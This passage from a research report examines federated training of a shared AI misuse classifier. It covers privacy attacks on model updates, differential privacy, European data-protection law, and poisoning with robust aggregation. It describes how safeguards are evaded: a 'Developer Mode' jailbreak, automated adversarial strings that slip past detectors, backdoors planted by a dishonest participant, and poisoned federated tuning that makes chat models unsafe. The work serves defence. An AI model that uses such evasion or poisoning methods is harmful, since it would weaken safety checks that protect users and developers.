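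SCAFFOLD sometimes fails. Its AUROC fell to 0.540 in one of Yu and colleagues' tests on unevenly divided data, although it had nearly matched the other methods on evenly divided data. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) found that SCAFFOLD generally performed well but failed to train in a highly heterogeneous setting. *RegionFed* (2026) reports that SCAFFOLD scored about 80% on a small image network but below 10% on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Since a joint misuse classifier would probably be a transformer, FedProx is a better first choice.

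AI developers could also reduce client drift by averaging their models every few training steps, since they can handle the extra communication. But none of these methods resolves conflicts between developers' rules. They bring the classifier closer to one trained on pooled data, and the pooled data would still contain opposite labels for the same prompt.

### A shared body with local final layers

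Personalised federated learning lets each participant keep part of the model to itself, often just the final layer, much as the drug companies did in MELLODDY. One developer's final layer could then flag an election leaflet that another's allows, provided the shared part distinguishes leaflets from other political writing.

Yüksel, Yılmazer Metin and Dikbıyık (2026), in *When Is Personalized Federated Learning Worth Its Deployment Cost?*, simulated personalised federated learning with images and heart recordings. They compared six levels of personalisation, from none to the whole network, and subtracted a penalty for computing and other costs from each participant's macro-F1. Without this penalty, when data differed greatly between participants, 53% of participants in one image dataset did best by personalising more than the final layers. With a moderate penalty, 62% of participants in another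 dataset did best with no personalisation.

Their results also suggest that developers could agree on one design. Using the best single level for everyone scored only 6.5% lower on the combined measure of accuracy and cost than choosing the best level for each participant. But the advantage may not carry over to prompts, which are very different from images and heart recordings. In *Lightweight Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Computing with Statistical and Device Heterogeneity* (2025), some personalised methods that had worked well on simpler data did worse than federated averaging on a text task.

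A local final layer also learns only from its owner's labels, and confirmed cases of misuse are scarce. Piet and colleagues tested a jailbreak detector by training only the last layer of a language model. With new human labels every week, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. With its own predictions as labels, it caught 95.6%, slightly less than the 96.4% it caught without retraining. A developer with a local final layer would therefore need a steady supply of confirmed cases. It would still benefit from a shared part that represents unfamiliar attacks well, but it could not directly use its rivals' labels.

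### Putting the policy into the input

Another way to handle conflicting rules is to give the classifier the written policy along with the prompt. The classifier then estimates whether the prompt breaks that policy, so the same prompt can correctly be labeled "misuse" under OpenAI's rules and "harmless" under Anthropic's. Each developer would attach its own policy to its training examples and, later, to the prompts it wants classified. Each could then benefit from its rivals' labels even where their rules differ.

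O'Neill and colleagues built an early version. They first trained a small model on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, placing a description of the relevant policy before each prompt. The resulting model outperformed models trained for a single policy and needed fewer examples of each new task. Its best versions needed fewer than 1,000, compared with up to 5,000 for the single-policy models.

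This variety matters because six developers would supply only about six policies. The classifier could learn to use each policy's text only to identify the developer, ignoring the rules themselves. It would then fail as soon as a developer changed a rule. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by changing a permission, condition or exception in the policy while keeping the record of an AI agent's actions fixed, then updating the label. It also changed the agent's actions while keeping the policy fixed. *SingGuard* (2026) uses similar altered labels for a guard that covers text and images, and lets operators replace its default rules at the time of use.

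Feng and colleagues compared AdaGuard with Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, and with the guard described in *DynaGuard* (2025), which also takes a written policy. They used their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and DynaGuard's, called DynaBench. About half the cases in each were violations, so guessing would give an accuracy of around 50%:

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
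| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard, 4 billion parameters | 89.3% | 71.8% |

Both guards that take a written policy beat the one with fixed categories on both tests, but each did much better on the test set that came with it. So their ability to apply unfamiliar rules is still limited. AdaGuard was wrong on 10.7% of AdaptiveSafety cases, about twice the 5% average error that opposite labels would make unavoidable in the earlier example. The two figures are not directly comparable because the AdaptiveSafety cases are deliberately difficult. Still, a classifier that misapplies policies could lose more accuracy than it gains by resolving conflicts.

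False positives are a further obstacle. DynaGuard's results on DynaBench imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of conversations that followed the rules, around 90 times the 0.1% rate that Anthropic used for several of its classifiers. Such a guard would be better suited to the second stage of a system like Anthropic's, where it also wouldn't have to process a long policy with every prompt.

Published usage policies would also be too brief. OpenAI's single clause on cyber activity does not specify how to judge a request to flood one's own website with traffic, so developers would need their internal enforcement guidelines. They could keep these with their local training data without sending them to the coordinator. The classifier's input would also have to state whether the account has permission for security testing, because even the most detailed policy does not identify the user.

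### Attacks that work on one model

One jailbreak in Piet and colleagues' collection told ChatGPT to act as if it were in a fictional "Developer Mode". A joint classifier could easily learn to recognise such text. This would do other developers little harm, since honest users rarely send it, but it would also help them little if their models already refused such requests.

Automated attacks are harder to detect. Some tools search for a string of characters that defeats a model's safeguards, and the string may look like nonsense. The researchers' retrained detector had learned from hand-written jailbreaks. Of the automated attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 14% of those from one tool and 10% of those from another.

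They also tested a method that judges a suspected jailbreak by its effect on a model's replies. A language model separates the harmful question from the surrounding text, and the system replaces that question with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the replies include at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak. The method caught 79% and 51% of the same automated attacks. Its false positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking, but a developer could run the method on its own model, have staff check what it flags, and use the confirmed attacks in the next round of joint training.

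How well a classifier works on replies can also depend on which model wrote them. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, instead of GPT-5 nano. The joint guard's AUROC on Agent-SafetyBench fell from 0.726 to 0.637, apparently because the agents' messages were shorter and harder to separate. It still beat the detector trained on pooled data, which scored 0.580.

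Some detectors perform much worse than others after a change of model. XG-Guard, which looks for unusual agents without labelled examples, scored 0.396 on one kind of planted attack after such a change, which is worse than guessing. Every detector trained on labelled examples scored at least 0.865. A joint classifier that read only prompts would be less affected by differences between models. However, Anthropic's experience suggests that reading the prompt and reply together protects better against disguised requests, so developers might prefer to include replies and test the classifier separately on each company's model.

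### How often to retrain

A shared classifier also has to keep up as attacks change. In an experiment by Piet and colleagues, retraining a detector weekly on its own predictions was enough to do this. Monthly retraining worked just as well on the final month's data, catching 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 94.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

Both detectors had started with a month of human-labelled examples. The researchers also tried starting with only one week of them, and here the source of later labels mattered more than the schedule. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

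| Retraining | New human labels | Detector's own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Every month | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

A detector retrained every two months on its own predictions caught 95.5%, the same as one that was never retrained. With human labels, retraining every two months worked almost as well as retraining weekly. This is encouraging for joint training, because if participants contributed confirmed cases, they could release a new version every month or two and have enough time for legal and security checks.

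But attackers who test their prompts against a widely used joint classifier would probably make it outdated sooner than these jailbreaks from 2023 did. Monthly retraining is therefore a reasonable starting point, and developers should retrain sooner if the classifier begins to miss more newly confirmed cases. For entirely new kinds of attack, developers would need to send each other examples or descriptions within days, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and use them to update their own detectors before the next release of the joint classifier.

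## Do shared updates give away user data or trade secrets?

In federated learning, each developer keeps conversations on its own servers and shares model updates computed from them. These updates can reveal some of what the conversations contain, and regular retraining would give rivals new updates to study in every round.

The lightest design for a joint classifier, a single layer on top of a shared text encoder, shows how this happens. Its score for a prompt is p = σ(w · a + b), where a is the prompt's embedding. Suppose a developer takes one training step on a single prompt, with a label y of 1 for misuse or 0 for harmless. The parameters then change as follows:

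change in w = η · (y − p) · a

change in b = η · (y − p)

Here η sets the size of the step. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives the embedding. For example, if w changes by (0.08, −0.04, 0.12) and b by 0.04, the embedding must be (2, −1, 3). So sending this update would be much like sending the embedding, which can reveal nearly as much as the prompt.

A training step on 1,000 prompts changes w by a weighted sum of 1,000 embeddings, and recovering the individual embeddings from that sum is much harder. Jayathilaka's detector has only 385 parameters, so an update has too few values to determine all 1,000. An attacker would get far more information from an update to a classifier with millions of parameters.

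### What attackers have recovered

Some attacks use an update to reconstruct text the attacker has never seen. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested one on classifiers built on BERT, a family of small language models similar to the standalone text model that would suit a first joint classifier. The attack starts with invented text and adjusts it until it would produce nearly the same update as the real text. It recovered up to 92.9% of the training data and still worked well when each training step used as many as 128 examples. However, the attacker needs a single participant's update, which secure aggregation hides.

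A participant can attack the total instead. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out which words the other participants' data contain, proposes sentences, and keeps those whose effect on the model matches the total. It then subtracts the effect of those sentences and searches again. With four other participants, each training on 32 short sentences, the program recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first search and 49 after subtracting those, and produced no false ones.

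The attack gets weaker as the total covers more text. With 512 sentences, it recovered just over 40%. In the largest tests, with up to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), recovery fell towards zero. By comparison, a developer that trained on 60,000 conversations of 500 tokens each would use 30 million tokens. The attack also targets models that learn to predict every next word, and their updates contain more clues than those of a model that learns one label per prompt. The attack shows that adding updates together doesn't guarantee privacy, but not that rivals could read prompts from a joint misuse classifier.

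Other attacks, called membership inference, test whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that uses one participant's update from a single round. The update to a layer is a mixture of that layer's inputs, so a text from the training data fits into the mixture almost perfectly, while other texts leave a remainder.

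With 16 texts per batch, the test had an AUROC of 1.0 on two collections of short texts for all four models, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. On long film reviews, it scored between 0.73 and 0.87. Larger batches also made the test less accurate, but how much depended on which part of the model the participants trained. These are the AUROCs for the largest model on short texts:

| Part trained | 64 texts | 256 texts | 1,024 texts |
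|---|---|---|---|
| One of the model's own layers | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.963 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| Another type of adapter | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.637 |

Waiting for training to stabilize did not weaken the test, which was as accurate on BERT after 400 passes over the data as after one. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that the test relies on. Deng and colleagues set it aside as too resource-intensive, but six large companies could have the resources to run it.

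Membership inference can confirm that a text was in the training data only if the attacker already has an exact copy of it. Rival developers might well have such copies, because someone who moves between services can paste the same prompt into each.

An attacker who sees only the finished model may learn much less. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 82.6% of training texts after all the parameters of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were trained, but only 1.5% after training with LoRA. But LoRA offered almost no protection in the tests on updates, so developers need to test the updates and the released classifier separately.

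Today's success rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 just by observing one round of honest training. Text is harder to reconstruct, but attacks on text are improving too.

### Why a small group offers little cover

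Even with secure aggregation, each participant can subtract its own update from the total to get the sum of the others' updates. In the earlier example with updates of 5, 3 and 4, A learned only that B and C had contributed 7 between them. With only two participants, secure aggregation doesn't hide either one's update from the other. If C had not taken part, the total would have been 8, and A could have subtracted its 5 to get B's update of 3.

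This can happen even in a larger project if only some participants train in each round. In the *FedDetox* experiment, the coordinator chose two of ten simulated participants per round, so either could have worked out the other's update from the average. AI developers can avoid this by all taking part in every round.

Combining updates from six developers would hide each one's update better than combining fewer, but not as well as one might expect. If four of them shared their updates with each other, they could subtract them from the total to get the sum of the other two. If one developer supplied 90% of the training examples, the total would mostly reflect that developer's update, however many others took part.

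### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result that others see. A training procedure M, which includes random noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, any result is at most about 1.65 times as likely with the person's data as without it, apart from a small allowance δ (delta).

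Developers can achieve this in two steps. The first is clipping, which limits each person's contribution to the update. A contribution is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length exceeds a bound C, the developer scales the list down to length C. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, so with C = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8).

The second step is to add random noise to the sum of the clipped contributions. A standard formula for the noise's standard deviation, its typical size in each parameter, is

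noise = C · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, this gives about 10.6C.

Clipping without noise had no effect on the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. Every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery to zero. But noise that stops one attack may be far too weak to satisfy the definition of differential privacy, which covers every possible attack.

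Every round also uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that developers are willing to allow. If ten rounds use the same person's data at ε = 0.5 each, simple addition gives a total of 5. The budget applies to each person separately, so if someone's conversations are used for only one monthly version, later versions don't add to that person's total.

### Why rare attacks disappear

Suppose a new jailbreak appears in ten users' accounts. After clipping, those users can together change the update by at most 10C, and only if they all push it in exactly the same direction. The noise in that direction is typically 10.6C:

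| Accounts with the jailbreak | Largest possible signal | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10C | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100C | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000C | 94 |

With ten accounts, the noise would outweigh the signal and push the classifier the wrong way about one time in six, even in this best case. With 1,000 accounts, the noise would barely matter. Adding users who have never seen the jailbreak would not help, because the signal would still come from the same ten accounts.

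Running more rounds would not raise the ten accounts' combined contribution above the noise either. To stay within a total ε of 0.5 over ten rounds, developers would need to add noise of about 34C in each round. The ten accounts could then contribute up to 100C in total, but the accumulated noise would be about 106C.

This is a serious problem because developers want each other's data mainly for attacks they have not yet seen. Differential privacy hides anything that depends on only a few people, as a new attack does at first. Anthropic's published cyber cases include 13,873 actions recorded over a year, covering 482 techniques. That is an average of about 29 actions per technique, or two or three a month. Many techniques probably came from only a few accounts in any given month, so differential privacy could hide them.

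Developers could choose weaker privacy protection, such as ε = 5. Noise of about C would then be enough, so an attack from ten accounts could stand out clearly. But some results could be 148 times as likely with a person's data as without it, which is a weak guarantee for someone whose harmless medical question was among the training examples.

Noise also makes the classifier less accurate overall. When Deng and colleagues added enough noise to defeat their membership test, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from about 91% to 51%. With less noise, accuracy was 84%, but the test's AUROC was as high as 0.996, where 1 is a perfect score. Their batches contained at most 16 texts, so a developer that added the same noise to a sum over thousands of users would probably lose much less accuracy.

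The noise would also harm a small classifier less than a large one, because noise is added to every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At 10.6C per parameter, the total length is about 208C for Jayathilaka's 385 parameters and 10,600C for a million.

Developers need even more noise if they don't trust each other. If they trust the coordinator to add the noise, 10.6C is enough. If each of six developers instead adds that amount to its own update, the combined noise is about 26C, and an attack must involve roughly two and a half times as many accounts to stand out as clearly.

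Differential privacy therefore suits attacks that are already common, such as a jailbreak circulating on a public forum. For new attacks, developers would do better to share individual examples with personal details removed.

### Protecting an example, a user or a company

The strength of the guarantee depends on what D and D′ differ by. In the definition above it was one person's data, but developers can choose a smaller or larger unit:

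| Unit | What the guarantee hides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One prompt or conversation | Weak protection for people with many similar conversations |
| User | Everything from one account | Attacks from few accounts disappear |
| Company | Everything from one developer | A small group learns almost nothing |

If a user has 50 conversations in the training data and each has a guarantee of ε = 0.5, the guarantee for all 50 together is only ε = 25, which is no practical protection. Per-user protection avoids this by clipping each account's total contribution. However, a person with several accounts still gets less protection than the stated ε suggests. So does a fraud ring with 1,000 accounts, which means the classifier could learn the ring's methods even though they come from a single group.

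Per-company protection would hide whether a developer's data had any effect. But after clipping, six developers could together contribute at most 6C, which is less than the noise of 10.6C, so the classifier would learn almost nothing. AI developers therefore can't realistically use noise to hide one company among six, the way phone companies can use it to hide one phone among millions. They can still use noise to protect their users, but they need other ways to protect their trade secrets.

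### What rivals could learn about each other

An update can reveal which words a developer's users write. Many language models store a row of parameters for each token, and in some designs, training changes only the rows for tokens in the data. On one such model, Shrikanth and colleagues identified 866 of the 921 tokens that other participants had used, with no false positives. Such a list might reveal a developer's growing market in Brazil or the name of a customer's unreleased product. Participants can remove this clue by agreeing not to train those rows. Feng and colleagues report that this does not make the model less useful, though their attack still worked.

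Updates can also reveal how much misuse a developer finds. In the single-layer design, the change in b reflects the average of y − p over the training data. If a rival knows that the current classifier gives an average score of 0.01 and works out from the update that the average of y − p is 0.04, it can infer that 5% of the examples are misuse. That share might reflect how the developer selected its examples rather than its actual traffic, but revealing it could still embarrass the developer. If all participants used an agreed share of misuse examples, an update would reveal little about how much misuse each one finds.

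The most sensitive secret is probably a weakness in a developer's safeguards. Any participant can run the same prompts through two successive versions of the classifier and see which scores rise sharply. If the score rises for a jailbreak that this participant has never reported, another developer has probably seen it. The jailbreak's wording may show whose model it targets. Noise added to protect users would hide this only if few accounts had used the jailbreak. It is safer for developers to fix the weakness before including the jailbreak in joint training, although this delays the benefit to others.

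Membership inference could reveal a developer's business customers. Many businesses put the same long instructions before every request. A rival developer that had served one of these businesses would know its instructions and could test whether they were in another developer's training data. Developers could reduce this risk by removing these instructions before training, but the classifier would then miss misuse that depends on them.

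Keeping a private final layer, as the drug companies did in MELLODDY, would hide how each developer applies its own rules, but not what the shared layers learned from that developer's data. Developers with especially sensitive business customers might therefore exclude those customers' data from training.

### How European regulators treat models and updates

If an update contains personal data, sending it to a competitor is subject to the General Data Protection Regulation. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should assess each case (EDPB, 2024). Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant.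 *PETLP* (2025), a guide to using social media data in AI research, quotes the EDPB's statement that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

Regulators disagree about whether large language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argues that they do not, although the law still covers their training, inputs and outputs. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) describe this disagreement in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. They regard federated learning updates as repeated releases of a model's parameters. On that view, each update needs the same scrutiny as a finished model.

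The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. In one example, which closely resembles the small-group problem, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000, while an internal report gives the total for five of them, €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

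A rival AI developer has the skills and computing power to run published attacks, so an update is more likely to count as personal data when a rival holds it than when an ordinary company does. A contract that forbids such attacks would help, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. The protection also has to work for every individual in the data, so a low average success rate would not be enough if an attack could reliably expose one person.

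Using a neutral coordinator would not necessarily avoid these rules. If the Frontier Model Forum combined updates purely on the developers' behalf, it would probably be a processor. Under the draft, whether data is personal for a processor depends on whether it is personal for the company that controls it. The developers still hold the original conversations, so the updates could count as personal data for the Forum even if masks prevented the Forum from reading them.

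The developers might also share legal responsibility for the training. Under European case law, a company that helps decide why and how to process personal data can be a joint controller even if it never has access to it. Each developer would also need to tell users who receives their data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone, because Europe's highest court has ruled that this duty depends on whether the data is personal for the company collecting it.

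None of this prohibits joint training. Developers could still rely on legitimate interests, and sending updates should be easier to justify than sending whole conversations. But developers should treat updates as personal data unless tests and a formal guarantee give good reason not to.

Good evidence about leaks will be hard to produce. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. With 1,000 training records, we would expect one false flag, so a few real leaks might go unnoticed. They recommend first trying each test on models with known leaks, and reporting results for the most vulnerable records as well as the average. Differential privacy would give a guarantee that does not depend on the attack, but they know of no data protection authority that has said which values of its parameters, ε and δ, are acceptable.

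Developers need this evidence before they release anything, because they cannot recall updates or classifiers that rivals have copied. When a user asks a developer to erase their data, the developer can delete the conversation from its own servers, but removing the conversation's influence from the classifier might require every developer to retrain. The developers could ask a regulator to supervise a trial in a regulatory sandbox, a programme for testing new technology under official guidance. They could then agree, before the first round of training, which attacks to test, what results are acceptable and how to handle erasure requests.

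## What if a participant or its users supply bad data?

Poisoning means corrupting a model by feeding it false data or false updates during training. Developers that train a classifier together cannot inspect each other's data, so bad data from one of them could make the classifier less effective for all of them.

### Where bad data comes from and what it does

Outsiders can poison a classifier without breaking into any system, because a developer that trains on its own traffic uses some data from people who want to fool the classifier. If enough accounts send misleading traffic and the developer mislabels it, the resulting model update will be wrong even though the developer followed the agreed procedure. The danger is greatest when a classifier's own predictions serve as labels, as in the weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested, because the classifier then trains on its mistakes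 from the previous week.

Joint training dilutes false examples from one developer but lets them affect every participant's classifier. If they make up 10% of the training data of a developer with a weight of 0.3, they make up only 3% of the combined data. Clipping each account's contribution, as developers would for differential privacy, limits what someone can do with a few accounts but is much less effective against a group that controls thousands.

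A dishonest participant has more power than an outsider because it controls the entire update it sends to the shared model. AI developers, like the drug companies in MELLODDY, would want an accurate model for their own use. That incentive would not deter an intruder or a disloyal employee, though, and a dishonest developer could sabotage the shared model and secretly use a corrected copy.

Honest mistakes are probably the most common source of bad data. Staff may misread a rule, or a software fault may swap two labels. A model update trained on that data can look just like sabotage, as can an update from a developer whose users or rules are different.

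Bad data from any of these sources can have three effects:

| Effect | What changes | How soon developers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| More misses | The classifier catches less misuse | Slowly, because they rarely learn of missed cases |
| More false alarms | It flags more harmless conversations | Quickly, because customers complain |
| A hidden exception | It works normally except on inputs with a particular feature | Perhaps never, because ordinary tests do not contain the feature |

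Hidden exceptions, or backdoors, are the most worrying because only the attacker knows how to get past the classifier. A labelling mistake is unlikely to create a backdoor that anyone could exploit.

### Combining updates without trusting all of them

Federated averaging has no protection against a bad update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a weighted average can tolerate even one participant that sends arbitrary values. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

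Suppose six developers send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and −8 to one parameter. The five honest updates average 1.04. The common rules give these results:

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all six values | −0.47 |
| Median | Takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle ones | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other four | 1.0 |
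| Krum | Picks the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

The mean moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The median barely changes, and it would stay between 1.0 and 1.05 whatever the sixth developer sent.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the number assumed to be bad. With six developers and one assumed bad, each score uses three neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while an update of −8 scores about 241. Krum selects the update with the lowest score. In a real classifier, Krum measures distance across all the parameters together and adopts one developer's whole update, so the other five contribute nothing in that round.

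Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 participants. Tolerating one bad participant therefore takes five developers, and tolerating two takes seven, so a group of six can tolerate only one. Even then, the guarantee depends on how similar the honest updates are. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a limit for a slightly adapted version of Krum:

squared error ≤ 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) · V

Here the error is the distance between the chosen update and the average of the honest updates, and V is the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. With six developers, one of them bad, the limit on the error is 7.5 V. If the honest developers' data differ greatly, V is large and the guarantee is weak.

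Weighting by data size can remove the protection entirely. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested robust aggregation on medical data from groups of four and six hospitals or regions. In a collection of skin images, one of six centres held 53.4% of the training data, so a median weighted by data size followed that centre even when every centre was honest. When the centre turned malicious, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. With the unweighted median, the attack itself lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points, although losing the centre's good data lowered it by another 7.5. For a joint misuse classifier, equal weights would be much safer if one developer supplied most of the examples.

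### Experiments with poisoned detectors

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated airlines that jointly trained a model to predict engine failures. In one test, a single participant planted a hidden exception that made the model report failing engines as healthy. In another, two participants sabotaged the model openly. With six participants, the results were as follows, with prediction error measured in flight cycles:

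| Rule | Hidden exception succeeds | Error with no attack | Error with two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 45.8% | 16.5 | 84.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 18.2% | 16.7 | 84.0 |
| Median | 11.6% | 16.4 | 37.3 |
| Krum | 3.4% | 18.4 | 20.6 |

Krum gave the best protection but made the model less accurate when every participant was honest. It also withstood two saboteurs, but its guarantee doesn't cover that many, so developers should not count on that result. With only four participants, the hidden exception succeeded 94.9% of the time under federated averaging, so each additional honest participant helps.

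The exception barely affected ordinary test results. With six participants and federated averaging, it raised the error on normal data only from 16.5 to 16.9. Giving each participant its own final layer did not help, because the exception was in the shared part of the model. AI developers that copied MELLODDY's design would therefore still be vulnerable to such exceptions.

In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of fake GPS signals trained by ten simulated drones. When two of the drones were malicious, the share of fake signals that the detector caught fell from 53% to 36%, but its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In a misuse classifier, such a loss would be even harder to see in overall accuracy, because misuse is so rare.

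The attackers did more damage when the coordinator gave extra weight to participants that reported high accuracy, because they could lie about their accuracy. The researchers instead had the coordinator test every submitted model on its own trusted examples. When the drones had similar data, these tests identified both attackers in every round. When the mix of real and fake signals differed moderately between drones, the tests identified neither attacker, and a median provided most of the remaining protection.

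In the same experiment, Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best, protected the detector much less well when there were more attackers than the two it was set to tolerate. Compared with an honestly trained detector, the hidden exception raised the share of fake signals let through by 0.6 percentage points with two attackers and by 28 points with four.

A smaller experiment suggests that shared tests can catch careless participants. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three organisations that each trained a network intrusion detector and combined them by majority vote. One organisation had the wrong label on up to 60% of its training examples. The combined detector's accuracy stayed above 99.9%, while that organisation's own detector fell to 84.3% on a shared test. But with 20% of labels wrong, its detector still scored 99.8%, so the test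 would probably miss lower rates of mislabelling.

### Experiments with poisoned chat models

Research on language models has focused on chat models rather than classifiers. In an early study, *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ye, Chai and colleagues had ten simulated participants jointly train Meta's Llama 2, three of them on harmful data. In one test, an automated judge rated 66% of the model's replies to harmful requests as safe when all participants were honest, but 26% when three were malicious. The model remained about as helpful on ordinary requests. The best of six existing defences, Krum, raised the safe share to 28%.

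Repairing the finished model worked far better. After the coordinator trained it further on 1,000 examples written by another language model, 84% of its replies were safe. The coordinator of a misuse classifier could similarly end each version's training with a short round on trusted examples. This should correct general damage, but it might not remove a hidden exception that the trusted examples don't cover.

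*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on newer models. With Llama 3.1, the safe share fell from 76% to 21% when two of ten participants were malicious, and to 8% when five were. The researchers also trained a small detector to recognise malicious updates. With three malicious participants, its best version kept the safe share at 77%, compared with 21% for Multi-Krum and 15% for federated averaging. However, the detector needs labelled examples of malicious updates, works poorly on models other than the one it was trained on, and needs access to each participant's update.

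These results may make robust aggregation look weaker than it would be for a group of AI developers. In both studies, only three of the ten participants trained in each round, fewer than the five that Krum's guarantee requires. If three of the ten are malicious, they outnumber the honest participants in about 18% of rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that in such rounds, no rule that uses only the current updates can reliably separate good updates from bad ones. Six developers that all trained in every round would avoid this problem as long as most of them were honest.

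Unlike a chat model, a classifier also gives a simple output that can be checked against a correct label. This makes damage easier to measure, so the experiments on detectors are more relevant. But those experiments used engine readings, radio signals and network traffic, where the range of possible inputs is far smaller than in language. A hidden exception in a text classifier could depend on almost any phrase.

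### The developer that alone sees a new attack

Robust aggregation can also remove the information developers most want from one another. Suppose one developer discovers a new jailbreak that the other five have never seen. The six updates to a relevant parameter are 0.0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1 and 3.0, with the last coming from the developer who found the jailbreak. Taking the mean gives 0.52, so the joint classifier learns something about the jailbreak, whereas taking the median gives 0.05 and it learns almost nothing. The developers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether 3.0 comes from a discovery or from sabotage.

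The loss can be large even when nobody attacks. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. When different participants held different digits, federated averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with the two robust rules, Krum and the median, had learned only the two or three most common digits. A misuse classifier trained with these rules would likewise miss new jailbreaks, which would also be rare in the data.

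*FUSE* (2026) measured which honest updates such defences reject. One existing method, which screens updates by their size, rejected 22% to 36% of the honest updates from participants whose data the model handled worst. A developer facing a new attack would be one of those participants. The paper's own method rejected at most 9.7% of those participants' honest updates while removing at least 86% of the malicious ones.

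Excluding participants with faulty labels has a similar drawback. In one experiment in *AntiFLipper* (2025), 40% of participants had wrong labels on a quarter of their data. The defence identified all of them, but the resulting model was less accurate than one trained with federated averaging (72.1% versus 73.6%), because excluding them also removed their correct labels. If a developer has made an honest mistake, asking it to fix the labels is better than excluding it.

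A gentler rule, centred clipping, shrinks updates that lie too far from a reference point instead of discarding them. With a reference point of 0 and a limit of 1, the update of 3.0 would become 1.0 and the average would be 0.18. The new jailbreak would still have some influence, but a saboteur could have just as much. In Malkani's tests, clipping without size weights reduced accuracy by almost nothing when all participants were honest. When the largest participant attacked, the attack itself lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points in two of the collections and by 8.7 in the third.

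Centred clipping therefore seems a better default than Krum or the median for six developers that know one another. They should treat an unusual update as a reason to investigate, not as proof of sabotage. The developer that sent it could give the others a few examples, with personal details removed, so that they can check the labels.

### Checking updates that nobody can read

The median, Krum and centred clipping all require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If the coordinator sees only that six updates total −2.8, it cannot tell that one of them was −8. Developers would have to choose between protecting their updates from the coordinator and letting it look for sabotage, unless they can check an update without revealing it.

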